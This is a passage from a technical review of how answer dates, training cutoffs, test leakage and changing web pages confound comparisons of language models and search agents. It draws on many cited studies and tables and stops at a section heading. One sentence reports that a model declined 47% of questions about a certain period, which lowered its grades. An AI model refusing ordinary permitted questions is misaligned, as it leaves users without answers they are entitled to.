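| Update the answer | Knowledge as of the update | Requires rescoring the old systems' saved answers, or running them again |
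| Date the question | Knowledge of a stated time | Requires running the old systems again, because the question has changed |
| Store several dated answers | Knowledge as of whichever date the scorer selects | Still possible, using the original answers |
| Remove the question | Knowledge of facts that seldom change | Requires old results for each question, so that the scorer can leave out the same ones |

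**Updating** suits a buyer who wants to know how systems do today, but the new answer will go out of date too. Pletenev and colleagues list a Natural Questions item that asks which city will host the next Winter Olympics. The gold answer was Beijing, and they gave Milan as the answer for 2025. Milan hosted the Games in February 2026, so that answer is now out of date as well. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) introduces a dataset of questions graded by how soon their answers are likely to change, which could help maintainers decide what to recheck first.

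Updated answers can also favour one type of system. *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) scored two systems against answers current in February 2021. One retrieved passages from a Wikipedia snapshot of that month, and the other, BART, answered without retrieval. BART led by 28.8% to 26.6% on questions whose answers had stayed the same since 2018, but the retrieval system led by 11.5% to 5.3% on questions whose answers had changed. Though these leads are only 6 and 13 questions, the direction makes sense because BART's training data ended in early 2019. Differences in training cutoff need a separate correction.

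**Adding a date to a question** keeps its old answer true. "Who went number 1 in the WNBA draft as of 2017?" has the same answer in any later year. To build SituatedQA, Zhang and Choi had crowdworkers record the current and previous answers to questions from Natural Questions, with the dates each answer began and ended. Zhang and Choi then added "as of" and a date to the questions.

The extra words themselves affect results. Zhang and Choi also added dates to 400 questions whose answers do not change over time, so the dates should make no difference.

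| Exact match on the 400 stable questions | Retrieval system | BART | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a date | 44.2 | 27.2 | 17.0 |
| With a date | 28.8 | 19.5 | 9.3 |
| With a date, after training on dated questions | 39.8 | 26.0 | 13.8 |

Both systems got worse, and the gap between them nearly halved. The change in wording alone hurt one system more than the other. Current models may handle such phrases better, but the result is a good reason to add dates only to questions that need them and to run every system on the same wording.

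Even a question that specifies a date can be ambiguous, such as one about someone's total "to date" in 2025. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) gives each question an "effective year" and takes "to date" to mean the end of that year. Evaluators should include such a rule in the instructions to the models as well as apply it in scoring.

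**Storing several dated answers** takes more work at the start but preserves the most information. The scorer can use the original answers to reproduce an old result and the current ones for a new result, without changing the question. *A Benchmark for Generalizable and Interpretable Temporal Question Answering over Knowledge Bases* (2022) does something similar with parallel answers from Freebase and Wikidata. The scorer has to choose one date and apply it to every system, because accepting answers from any date gives outdated and current answers the same credit. When Zhang and Choi accepted an answer from any recorded date or none in particular, the retrieval system's score on SituatedQA rose from 19.4% to 28.1% and BART's from 16.2% to 24.0%.

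Removing changeable questions is the simplest fix, and Pletenev and colleagues recommend it unless someone maintains a benchmark that renews its questions. It usually changes the average score only slightly. In their sample of Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 39.9% on stable questions and 34.4% on changeable ones without any documents. Removing the changeable questions, which make up 18% of the sample, would raise its score by about one point, or by about half a point if the model were given the right passages.

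Removing questions whose answers change also prevents the test from measuring differences in up-to-date knowledge. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, it would discard exactly the questions on which the models' ranking depends on the date. It doesn't guarantee a stable test either, because questions can be misclassified. Pletenev and colleagues' classifier labeled "How many works has Stephen King written?" as having a fixed answer and a question about the area of Liechtenstein as having a changing one. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) describes a more direct filter, which rejects a question if any fact behind its answer is missing from the newest Wikidata. Maintainers can repeat this with each new snapshot, though the set shrinks each time unless they replace the rejected questions.

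When comparing systems, it is usually best to keep several answers to a question whose answer has changed, each labelled with its date, and to report scores on the original and current answers side by side. If the two scores rank the systems differently, the ranking depends on the date of the answers. Removing such questions is reasonable if the purpose is to test reasoning or reading and the facts are incidental.

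Whichever repair they choose, auditors should select the questions to check without looking at which systems got them wrong. If they examine only one system's failures, they will mostly find the gold errors that lowered that system's score, and the repaired benchmark will favour it.

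## Comparing language models whose training data end at different dates

Evaluators can choose which Wikipedia snapshot a system searches and which gold answers count as correct, but they usually can't control what a language model learned in training. Two models in the same ranking may have training cutoffs a year or more apart, and retraining one to match the other would cost far more than the evaluation.

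### The blurred snapshot inside a model

Developers usually state one cutoff date for a model. But training text contains copies of the same pages from many years, so a model's knowledge of a particular source may be much older than the stated date. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the version of a source that a model matches most closely.

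"Dated Data: Tracing Knowledge Cutoffs in Large Language Models" finds each model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia by measuring its perplexity on monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. Perplexity is low when a model predicts a text well, which often means that it trained on that text or something very similar. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest average perplexity.

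Three models trained on the Pile, a public dataset, best matched the March 2020 version of Wikipedia, which is the version included in the Pile. RedPajamas was trained on data that include a Wikipedia dump from March 2023, but it best matched Wikipedia from mid-2019.

Cheng and colleagues looked for the reason in the training data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajamas came from versions older than 2023. Much of this text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. A 2023 crawl can contain 2016 versions of Wikipedia articles. Developers run programs to remove duplicates, but these miss copies that differ slightly, in one case only in spacing. The Falcon models' web dataset excludes wikipedia.org but still contains copies of its articles from other sites.

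Removing duplicates from training data can also make a model's knowledge older. The Pile includes its Wikipedia dump three times on purpose, and a version of Pythia trained without the repeats has an earlier effective cutoff than the standard version.

The same lag appears in models' answers. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) uses 20,148 questions built from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. LLaMa2's answers agreed best with the facts of 2019, although its stated cutoff is September 2022. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on legal questions, describes a similar finding in medicine, where eight models often gave outdated verdicts because older literature dominates their training data.

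Measuring perplexity requires the probabilities a model assigns to words, which many companies don't provide. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) instead uses models' answers to questions about news events. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025. The researchers checked them by hand and kept the 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the event. The model that drafted the questions also graded each answer from 0 to 2, and the researchers used a statistical method to look for dates at which the average grade dropped.

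| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Drops in the grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023 and May 2024 |
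| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |

Asking a model for its training cutoff is a poor way to find it. Developers' stated cutoffs are better, but the one for gpt-oss-120b is ten months later than the drop in the model's performance.

At least 13 models from nine developers show a drop in grades at February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that models with two drops went through separate phases of training, but all nine developers are unlikely to have changed their training data in the same month. A change around that date in the questions, or in the web archives that developers share, seems more likely. Claude Sonnet 4 also declined 47% of the questions about events between its two drops, so refusals partly explain its lower grades there. For these reasons, the last drop is more informative than the first.

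### Two biases that pull in opposite directions

A later cutoff can raise a model's score because the training data may include the test questions with their answers, or events that happened after the older model's data ended. It can also lower the score where the gold answers are outdated. Jiang and colleagues measured this loss with their Evaluation Misleading Rate.

Both can happen to the same pair of models, as in this invented example. A test has 1,000 questions written in 2023. The older model's training data end just before the test's release, and the newer model's data end two years later. Both models get 60% of ordinary questions right. Since the release, 100 of the questions have appeared on web pages with their answers, and the answers to another 80 have changed.

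| Questions (invented numbers) | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 820 ordinary questions | 492 right | 492 right |
| 100 copied onto web pages | 60 right | 80 right |
| 80 with changed answers, scored by the 2023 answers | 48 right | 13 right |
| Total | 600 (60.0%) | 585 (58.5%) |
| 80 with changed answers, scored by current answers | 0 right | 35 right |
| Total with current answers | 552 (55.2%) | 607 (60.7%) |

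The two models are equally good on ordinary questions, but the newer one scores 1.5 points lower when graded against the old answers and 5.5 points higher when graded against the current ones. Correcting only one bias can make the comparison worse. If an evaluator removes the 100 copied questions but keeps the old answers, the newer model's deficit grows from 1.5 points to 3.9.

A model doesn't have to memorise an answer to benefit from having seen it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, worked this out for forecasting tests, in which a model gives the probability of an event that has already happened or failed to happen. The score is based on the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). If leaked information moves the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way towards the outcome, the squared error falls by the fraction

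$$w(2-w)$$

Suppose a model with no training data about an event's outcome would give the event a 40% chance, and the event did occur. The squared error is 0.36. If traces of the outcome in the training data move the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

In another experiment, researchers deliberately leaked the outcomes of forecasting questions to one of two copies of an open model. Both copies were trained on the same 95 million tokens (word pieces), including news-style documents about 988 questions, except that the documents stated the outcomes for only one copy. That copy had no advantage on questions without any such documents. Its squared error was lower than the other copy's by about 0.01 with one document per question and by 0.063 with 64.

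### Experiments that vary the gap between training and test

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, kept each test set fixed and changed the period of the training data, so that a harder test would not be mistaken for an ageing model. They trained GPT-2, a small language model by today's standards, on eight tasks, with about the same amount of data from each period. The effect was clearest when the task was to identify whether a Republican or a Democrat wrote a tweet. The table gives F1 scores.

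| Labelled training tweets | Test tweets from 2015 | Test tweets from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2015 | 91.4 | 48.4 |
| From 2020 | 45.8 | 78.0 |

The method is the same in both rows. The model with older data scores 45.6 points higher on the old tweets, and the one with newer data scores 29.6 points higher on the new tweets. Part of the reversal may come from a change in the mix of authors, since Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015 and the opposite was true by 2020.

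To compare tasks, Luu and colleagues calculated how fast scores fall. Let $S_{t' \to t}$ be the score of a model trained on period $t'$ and tested on period $t$. They define

$$D(t' \to t) = -(S_{t' \to t} - S_{t \to t}) \times \text{sign}(t' - t)$$

The sign makes $D$ negative when the training data is older than the test data and positive when it is newer, so losses in both directions lie along one rising line. The temporal degradation score is the slope of that line, averaged over the test periods. It is the average number of points lost for each period between training and test.

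The score was 7.72 for the political tweets but 0.26 for predicting the star ratings of Yelp reviews. For news summaries it was 1.38, while the three best systems in that task's public ranking were within one point of each other. A difference of one period in the training data could therefore affect results more than the choice among those systems.

These figures mostly measure the effect of the labelled examples used to train a model for a task. Giving the 2015 model extra unlabelled tweets from 2020 only raised its score on the 2020 test from 48.4 to 50.8. Current chatbots usually answer benchmark questions without task-specific training, so the figures do not apply directly to them.

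*Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?* (Liu and Ritter, 2022) replaced the test instead. CoNLL-2003 is a collection of Reuters stories in which systems must find names and classify them as people, places, organisations or other. Its test stories date from December 1996. Liu and Ritter labelled a similar amount of Reuters news from 5–7 December 2020 by the same rules, then tested more than 20 models on both sets. All the models had learned the task from the original 1990s stories.

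F1 changes ranged from a 20.25% loss to a 1.10% gain relative to the old score. T5-Large rose 11 places in the ranking and Stanza fell eight. A date effect alone could not have caused these differences between systems.

Liu and Ritter found little sign that scores fell because researchers had fitted their systems too closely to a test they had reused for almost 20 years. Across the models, each extra point on the old test went with about 2.7 extra points on the new one, whereas overfitting should have produced less than one. The date of the general text a model first learned from mattered more. ELMo, a language model from 2018, lost 5.7% when its text came from 2007–2011 but only 1.4% when Liu and Ritter retrained it on news from 2016–2019.

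Later studies cover larger models. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, introduced FreshBench, which tests models on newly published text and on questions about future events, such as President Biden's approval rating on a given day. They scored models on the text by how many bits they needed to encode each character, where fewer bits mean better prediction. Scores on BBC news got worse over time, while scores on Wikipedia articles stayed flat. A newly published document can describe old events, and almost 98% of a sample of the "new" Wikipedia articles described historical matters, which helps explain the flat scores.

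On the event questions, newer versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini scored higher than their predecessors, but their scores declined faster. A ranking made soon after release may therefore exaggerate a new model's lasting advantage. But a model with a higher score has more points to lose, so its score can fall faster in points without falling faster in percentage terms.

FreshBench also treats a model's release date as its cutoff. This rules out leaks from after that date, but it counts months that the model's training data doesn't cover as part of the "past". For Claude Sonnet 4, the last drop Pęzik and colleagues found was five months before its release in May 2025. Zhu and colleagues used the six months before release as the baseline for the text scores, which for such a model would already include most of the decline.

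If two systems' training data end at about the same time, changing the test date may hardly affect the gap between their scores. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) tested two question-answering systems that had both trained on answers from 2018. DPR retrieved passages from an old copy of Wikipedia, while T5 answered without retrieval. Scored against 2018 answers, DPR got 37.9% and T5 got 36.0%. Against 2021 answers, DPR got 17.1% and T5 got 17.4%. Each score fell by about 20 points, but the gap changed by only 2.2 points, or about seven of the 322 questions.

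### Testing after every model's cutoff

The most direct protection against leaked test items is to use only items published after the latest cutoff among the models. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) made this practical for programming by collecting problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and recording each one's release date. A slider on its public ranking lets readers choose a range of dates, and the site blurs the models that may have been trained on problems from that range.

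The precaution appears necessary. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with models whose training data ended in 2025. Those later models may have been trained on all the problems, but their exposure doesn't change at the two older models' cutoffs, so their scores show whether the problems themselves got harder. GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9.0 points relative to theirs at its own cutoff of October 2023, and Claude's fell by 9.5 points at its cutoff of April 2024. Neither model had a significant drop at the other's cutoff or at the other dates tested.

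A comparison on problems from the months between the two models' training cutoffs would probably have favoured Claude, since its training data could have included those problems and GPT-4o's could not. Neither model's training data could have included problems from May 2024 onwards.

Limiting the test to a window of dates leaves fewer problems. The sixth release of LiveCodeBench has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025, or about 44 a month. For a model that solves half the problems, the margin of error is about 3 points on the full set but almost 9 points on a three-month window of about 130 problems. That is as large as the score inflation from leaked problems that the window is meant to exclude. Comparing the models problem by problem estimates the gap between them more precisely than comparing two separate scores.

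A test window also becomes outdated as newer models are trained on later data. Zhang and Stadie list a cutoff of December 2025 for GPT-5.5 and January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, so the sixth release contains no problem later than either cutoff. In September 2026, *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, still described testing on a recent window of that release as common practice. This works for older models, but for the latest ones a recent window may reduce the overlap with training data and cannot rule it out, so evaluators need a test that keeps adding new questions.

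The name "LiveCodeBench" does not specify which problems were used or their dates. The first release had 400 problems, up to March 2024, and a later one had 713, up to September 2024. *Think Like Human Developers* (2025) left out LeetCode problems from before 2024 because its model had trained on them, and called the remaining 562 problems "LiveCodeBench" too. This was sensible, but its scores are not comparable with those on the full set. Published scores should include the release, the range of dates and the number of problems.

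Even when a test postdates every model's cutoff, a model with newer data can have an advantage. If one model's data end in 2023 and the other's in 2025, a question from 2026 is three years beyond the older model's data but only one year beyond the newer one's. This difference should matter little for a programming puzzle that requires no recent facts, but it gives the newer model a large advantage on a question about current politics, even though neither model has seen the answer.

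### Reading scores by the date of the item

Plotting each model's scores by the date of the test items uses the whole test instead of one date range. A drop at a model's own cutoff suggests that its training data included some of the earlier items, but both a drop and the lack of one can mislead.

Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on forecasting questions that were settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have seen the outcomes. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did better on the earlier half, a pattern that evaluators usually take as a sign of leaked answers. A model knows more about the period near its cutoff, and that knowledge gradually becomes outdated. Zhang and Stadie also proved that evaluators can't distinguish this legitimate advantage from leaks using scores alone, however many questions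 a test contains.

Conversely, scores that stay flat after a model's training cutoff do not prove that a test is uncontaminated. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 questions based on mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. Eight models did no worse on questions from papers published after their cutoffs, and on average they scored 2.2 points higher. But when three models had to fill in words blanked out of the papers' abstracts, their scores fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points after their cutoffs. Rewording LiveCodeBench problems without changing the solutions also removed the post-cutoff drop for GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

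So leaked text seems to help most when a question repeats its wording. In another test, on 40 papers known to be in one model's training data, a method for tracing influential training documents ranked the right paper first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones. Rewording questions may therefore be an easy way to reduce the benefit of leaked text, though it can also change their difficulty.

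Test items from before and after a model's training cutoff need to be similar in everything but date. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of how well models follow online discussions, found no consistent advantage for threads from before the models' cutoffs. However, the older threads came from Stack Exchange and the newer ones from Hacker News. If Stack Exchange threads are harder, that could hide the benefit of training on them.

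Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to get more from such data. One is to look for a sudden jump right at a known cutoff, as in the LiveCodeBench analysis, because ordinary knowledge should fade gradually. The other is to compare the model with a control model that cannot have seen the answers. If $\Delta^M$ is the tested model's loss in score from before the cutoff to after it, and $\Delta^{M_0}$ is the control's loss over the same questions, the estimated inflation from leaks is

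$$B = \Delta^M - \Delta^{M_0}$$

The control can be weaker than the tested model, but its knowledge has to fade at the same rate. For one Qwen model, a well-matched control showed no significant leak, while using the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the control raised the estimate to 0.055 on the squared-error scale. A weak model barely benefits from recent knowledge, so the calculation wrongly counts the stronger model's benefit as leakage. Even with a good control, the method can miss small leaks, because the smallest effect it could reliably detect in these tests was between about 0.05 and 0.10.

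### Fixing the date in the prompt or the evidence

To avoid penalizing a newer model for giving current answers, the evaluator can ask every model for facts from the same year. The year should be early enough for all the models to have learned about it, and the gold answers should come from that year too. Zhao and colleagues did this by adding "as of year" and the target year to each question, along with five dated examples. This brought LLaMa2's answers closer to the target year.

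Training the model on questions with answers from the target year worked better. It raised agreement with the 2022 answers by up to 62% relative to the original model, even though the questions named no year. This suggests that the model had already learned many of the newer facts but was not using them. But this training changes the model, so the score no longer applies to the version that people can download or buy.

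Putting a date in the prompt also has drawbacks. It does not solve the problem of leaked test items, and the wording can change the comparison. In SituatedQA, adding dates to questions with stable answers nearly halved the gap between two systems. A date cannot supply facts that a model never learned, either. Zhao and colleagues' adjusted models did better on 2021 than on 2022, the year LLaMa2's data ended.

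They also offer a scoring rule that gives partial credit for outdated answers. The credit shrinks by a fifth for each year between the answer's year and the target year, so an answer three years old earns about half. The rate is arbitrary, but the rule distinguishes a model that is slightly out of date from one that is wrong.

Another option is to give every model the same dated documents and ask it to answer from them. This tests how well models read and makes the cutoff less important, but it doesn't measure what they know. It also works only to the extent that models follow the documents, and Walters and colleagues found that a model may still give an outdated answer from memory. A model that has already seen the test question also keeps that advantage.

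### When the cutoff belongs in the score

A test meant to help someone choose a product should use current answers and not adjust for differences in training cutoff. People want models that know about recent events, and a buyer gets the model together with its training data, so they have no reason to care whether a correct answer comes from a better method or from newer text.

Seeing test questions during training, however, raises a model's score without helping it answer the buyer's other questions. In the invented example, the buyer should drop the 100 copied questions and score the remaining 900 against current answers. The newer model then leads by 58.6% to 54.7%, an advantage the buyer can use.

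A buyer cannot tell from the stated cutoff alone how current a model is on a particular subject. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B about lead in factory workers' blood, it relied on outdated US standards and did not mention a stricter European limit from February 2024. A test on recent material from the buyer's own field would reveal such gaps. How long the buyer plans to use the model also matters, because an advantage based on recent facts becomes less valuable as those facts change.

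The training cutoff is a confounder in comparisons of methods, such as two model designs or two ways of training, because newer text alone might raise the older method's score. ELMo's F1 on the 2020 news rose from 87.1 to 90.8 when Liu and Ritter replaced its training text. A rival that beat the original ELMo by two points on that test could have done so only because its training data was newer.

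The best control when comparing two methods is to train both on the same text. This is affordable for small models but rarely for large ones, and the result may still depend on the date of the text. Liu and Ritter also retrained Flair, a language model from the same period as ELMo. On the 2020 news, Flair led ELMo by 0.2 points when both were trained on text from 2007–2011, but ELMo led by 2.3 points when both were trained on text from 2016–2019.

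When retraining is too expensive, researchers can compare methods on questions that appeared after both models' training cutoffs and have answers that do not change. They can report scores on time-sensitive questions separately for readers choosing a product. A combined average suits neither purpose because it depends on the test's share of time-sensitive questions, just as TempEL's average depends on its share of new entities.

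## Comparing systems that search the live web

A model's training data stay fixed once training ends, but many systems now also search the web while they answer. Researchers can give their systems the same Wikipedia snapshot years apart, but the owner of a commercial search engine changes its index and ranking without notice, and site owners edit their pages. Two systems that send the same query a month apart may therefore retrieve different documents.

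The problem affects search agents. It also affects deep research agents, which search for longer and usually write a report with citations, and web agents, which also click, scroll and fill in forms.

### What can change between two runs

Web pages move or disappear, which can break benchmark tasks that depend on them. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions from 2025 whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. According to *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, some BrowseComp tasks stopped working because the pages behind them were gone. To repair these tasks, *UniACE* had two strong models search the web again for pages that still supported the answers, then stored copies of those pages.

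Other pages still exist, but the agent can't access them. *ScholarGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that failures in live tests often come from timeouts and from sites that block automated visitors. When a site blocks an agent, the agent loses points for a reason unrelated to its skill.

Later pages may also contain the test itself. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an open agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six sets of medical questions and looked for retrieved pages that contained both a question and its answer. Based on their counts, the agent retrieved such pages for 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, 8% in a medical selection from MMLU, and about 3% or less in each of the other four sets. It correctly answered 97.5% of the MedMCQA questions for which it had found such a page.

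Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflates scores by up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. They appear to have compared the search agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) with its score on those where no suspicious site, such as a host of datasets or exam questions, came up in the search (20.8%). But the agent found the answer online for only three of the 149, which can account for at most two points of the difference. The questions where no suspicious site came up may simply be harder.

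Another of their results is more worrying for comparisons between systems. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60% of a 100-question sample from MedQA, while Tongyi's agent did so for about 3% of the full set. The two checks may not have been identical, but a difference that large means leaked answers can help one agent far more than another, even if both run on the same day.

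### A frozen document collection

The most controlled design replaces the web with a stored set of documents. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built such a set for BrowseComp in *BrowseComp-Plus*. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it for web pages that supported every clue. They then downloaded the pages and dropped 137 questions for which at least one page was unavailable, in some cases because o3 had returned an address that didn't exist. Fourteen annotators spent over 400 hours checking the evidence and searching for missing evidence. The final benchmark contains 830 of the original 1,266 questions.

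A collection with only the right pages would make searching too easy. Chen and colleagues therefore added distractors, which they found by having GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries and searching Google for each one. The resulting collection has 100,195 documents.

With the documents fixed, they could change the retriever while keeping everything else the same. The table shows the percentage of questions each of five models answered correctly with BM25 keyword search and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural retriever.

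| Model | BM25 | Neural retriever |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3 | 36.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scores higher than both Claude models and GPT-4.1 with BM25, but lower than all three with the neural retriever. With 830 questions, its 3.5-point lead over Opus 4 is within the margin of error, but its 7.5-point deficit is not. A fair comparison of models therefore requires the same search tool as well as frozen documents, and the result may hold only for that tool. Scores also depend on how much the agent may read. GPT-4.1 normally received the first 512 tokens of each result, and letting it open whole documents raised its score from 35.4% to 43.6%.

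This approach makes the test less realistic. It also removes a third of the questions, probably not at random, because those with obscure or fragile sources were the hardest to document. The model o3 proposed much of the evidence and was also tested. It came second to GPT-5, and nobody knows whether searching among pages it had already found gave it an advantage.

The collection is also much smaller than the web. To test whether size matters, Chen and colleagues added general web pages to bring it to 9.77 million documents. They call this about ten times the original size, but it is almost 98 times. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the neural retriever and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25, so the neural retriever's advantage over BM25 shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. For the search agent Search-R1, it shrank from 6.5 points to 3.6.

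With the larger collection, the same retriever is still better but by a different margin, so Chen and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that their findings are unchanged. They also tested only two weak agents, so the test is poor evidence about GPT-5 or anything newer. A later variant, which *CORE* (2026) uses alongside the original, moves the questions to a collection of 553 million documents that others had built for a different purpose, and keeps a question only if that collection supports every step of the reasoning.

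Deep research reports have no single short answer, so they need a different kind of collection. *DR³-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) built a separate collection for each of 100 tasks. Volunteers supplied files they had used in real work, and a model proposed search keywords, some leading towards a solution and some away from it. The researchers stored the pages these searches returned and sorted them into useful evidence, misleading pages (outdated, one-sided or wrong) and noise. They wrote each task last, so that it required both the files and the stored evidence.

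They also compared the closed collections with live search, which few builders of frozen benchmarks do. Two models repeated some or all of the English tasks, searching the live web instead of the stored pages.

| Measure (out of 100) | Qwen3-235B, closed | Qwen3-235B, live | Gemini 2.5 Pro, closed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 48.3 | 48.0 | 57.1 | 57.8 |
| Required sources cited | 36.3 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 49.0 |
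| Factual accuracy | 59.0 | 60.3 | 76.3 | 75.9 |
| Instructions followed | 73.6 | 79.2 | 80.1 | 84.1 |

The overall scores barely move, and Gemini's lead grows only from 8.8 points to 9.8. Xie and colleagues conclude that the closed collections can reliably stand in for the web. They describe the citation of required sources as especially consistent, but Qwen's score on that measure fell by 8.3 points, the largest change in the comparison. Qwen's reports may not be worse, since the live web offers good sources that are not on the required list, but the steady average hides changes that cancel out. Because the two models are about nine points apart, the comparison also can't show whether a close ranking would stay the same on the live web.

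### Running every system at the same time

To show a buyer how products perform on the real web, with whatever search engine each one uses, an evaluator can run all the systems on the same tasks within a short period and score them immediately. The systems then search roughly the same web, although nobody can repeat the test later under the same conditions.

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the scoring date matters. Its 77 tasks are everyday requests, such as finding a bag under $75 that suits a full day's hiking. Many answers are acceptable, so the benchmark stores criteria instead of gold answers. A language model scores each result after checking its claims against the cited web pages, which the software fetches during scoring.

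To measure the effect of delay, Huang and colleagues saved one set of agent outputs and scored it three times. The average score was 68.98% at first, 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30 days. Prices and availability had changed, so claims that were true when the agent made them were no longer supported. Chance variation in the scoring is too small to explain the drop, because when another saved run was scored five times, all the scores were within a point of each other.

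If one company's agent is scored immediately and a rival's after 20 days, the rival's agent could therefore start about six points behind. Huang and colleagues do not report whether different agents' scores fall at the same rate as their outputs get older. An agent that cites a manufacturer's specification page may keep its score longer than one that cites a shop's current offers.

They then made two new runs of three agents, 30 days apart, and scored each run promptly. Scores no longer fell systematically, and the ranking by average score stayed the same. On individual tasks, 299 of 342 pairwise orderings of agents (87.4%) also stayed the same. This is encouraging, but the gaps between these agents were large compared with the changes between runs. In the main ranking, the top five entries passed between 37 and 42 of the 77 tasks, so a second run could reorder them.

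Even a short testing period can bias the comparison if one system runs on Monday and the other on Friday. Alternating the systems task by task spreads any change in the web evenly between them. Evaluators also need a log of the searches. *VistaHop* (2026), a benchmark for agents that search with images as well as text, records the search provider, the time, the queries, the ranked results and the rules for caching (reusing stored results). Such a log cannot recreate the web as it was, but it lets an auditor see whether a system failed because it never received the evidence. Wang and colleagues also recommend that evaluators publish the pages an agent visited, so that others can look for leaked answers.

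Old questions can still penalize correct answers in a live test. *DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by generating its questions from the current web. It picks a topic from Google Trends, finds an informative page and follows its links to build a tree of related pages. A language model acting as examiner writes a question that requires several of those pages, together with a checklist for marking the answers. Two agents answer, and the examiner compares their answers and asks harder follow-up questions until one agent is clearly ahead or a limit is reached.

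DR-Arena tested every pair of agents on the same 30 trees. Its ranking of six agents had a rank correlation of 0.94 with Search Arena, where people vote on answers without knowing which system wrote them. With six systems, this means the rankings differed only by swapping two adjacent systems. However, five of the six were within 17 rating points of one another on Search Arena, so the Search Arena order was uncertain.

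The questions are current, but their quality depends on the automatic process that writes them. Two experts audited a sample and judged 89.1% of the checklists factually correct. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that the choice of pages can disadvantage an agent that relies on different, possibly better, sources. A test next month would have new questions and a changed web, so its scores could not be compared directly with the old ones.

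### Rebuilding earlier versions of a site

Measuring how an agent copes when a website changes takes more than a single frozen collection or a single live run. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TIMEWARP*, test this on a working encyclopedia, news site and shop that they built in six versions each. They modelled the designs on archived pages from different periods of the web, from plain early layouts to modern ones with icons and pop-up advertisements. The articles, products and tasks are the same in every version, so any change in success comes from the design.

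The table shows the percentage of tasks that two models completed without extra training. In the first two rows, the models worked from screenshots with labels on the clickable parts. In the last row, Qwen3-VL-8B read the page's HTML instead.

| Model and input | 1 (oldest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (modern) | 6 (minimal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, screenshots | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 |
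| Gemma 3 12B, screenshots | 7.4 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, HTML code | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 |

With screenshots, Qwen's success rate varies by 18.8 points between versions, but with code it varies by only 7.4. Gemma leads on the three oldest designs and Qwen on the other three. In the additive model, this reversal is a system-by-date interaction. Each version has 103 test tasks, so a five-point lead is about five tasks, but the reversal follows a consistent pattern.

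Training on one version made agents less adaptable. Ishmam and Marino trained a text model, Qwen3-4B, on the oldest version. Its success rate fell steadily from 23.0% on that version to 9.7% on the modern one, where the untrained model scored 18.8%. Testing only on the oldest version would have shown a slight improvement from training, from 22.0% to 23.0%. Training on five versions gave success rates between 29.7% and 31.7% on all six, including the one left out of training.

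The results are clear because the test changed only the design of the sites and kept the facts fixed. This also limits them, since both change together on real sites. The sixth version is a minimal layout, not one from a later period, so the columns are not a strict timeline. The models are small and completed at most about two fifths of the tasks, whereas people completed about 97%, and stronger agents may vary less.

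### Searching only pages from before a date

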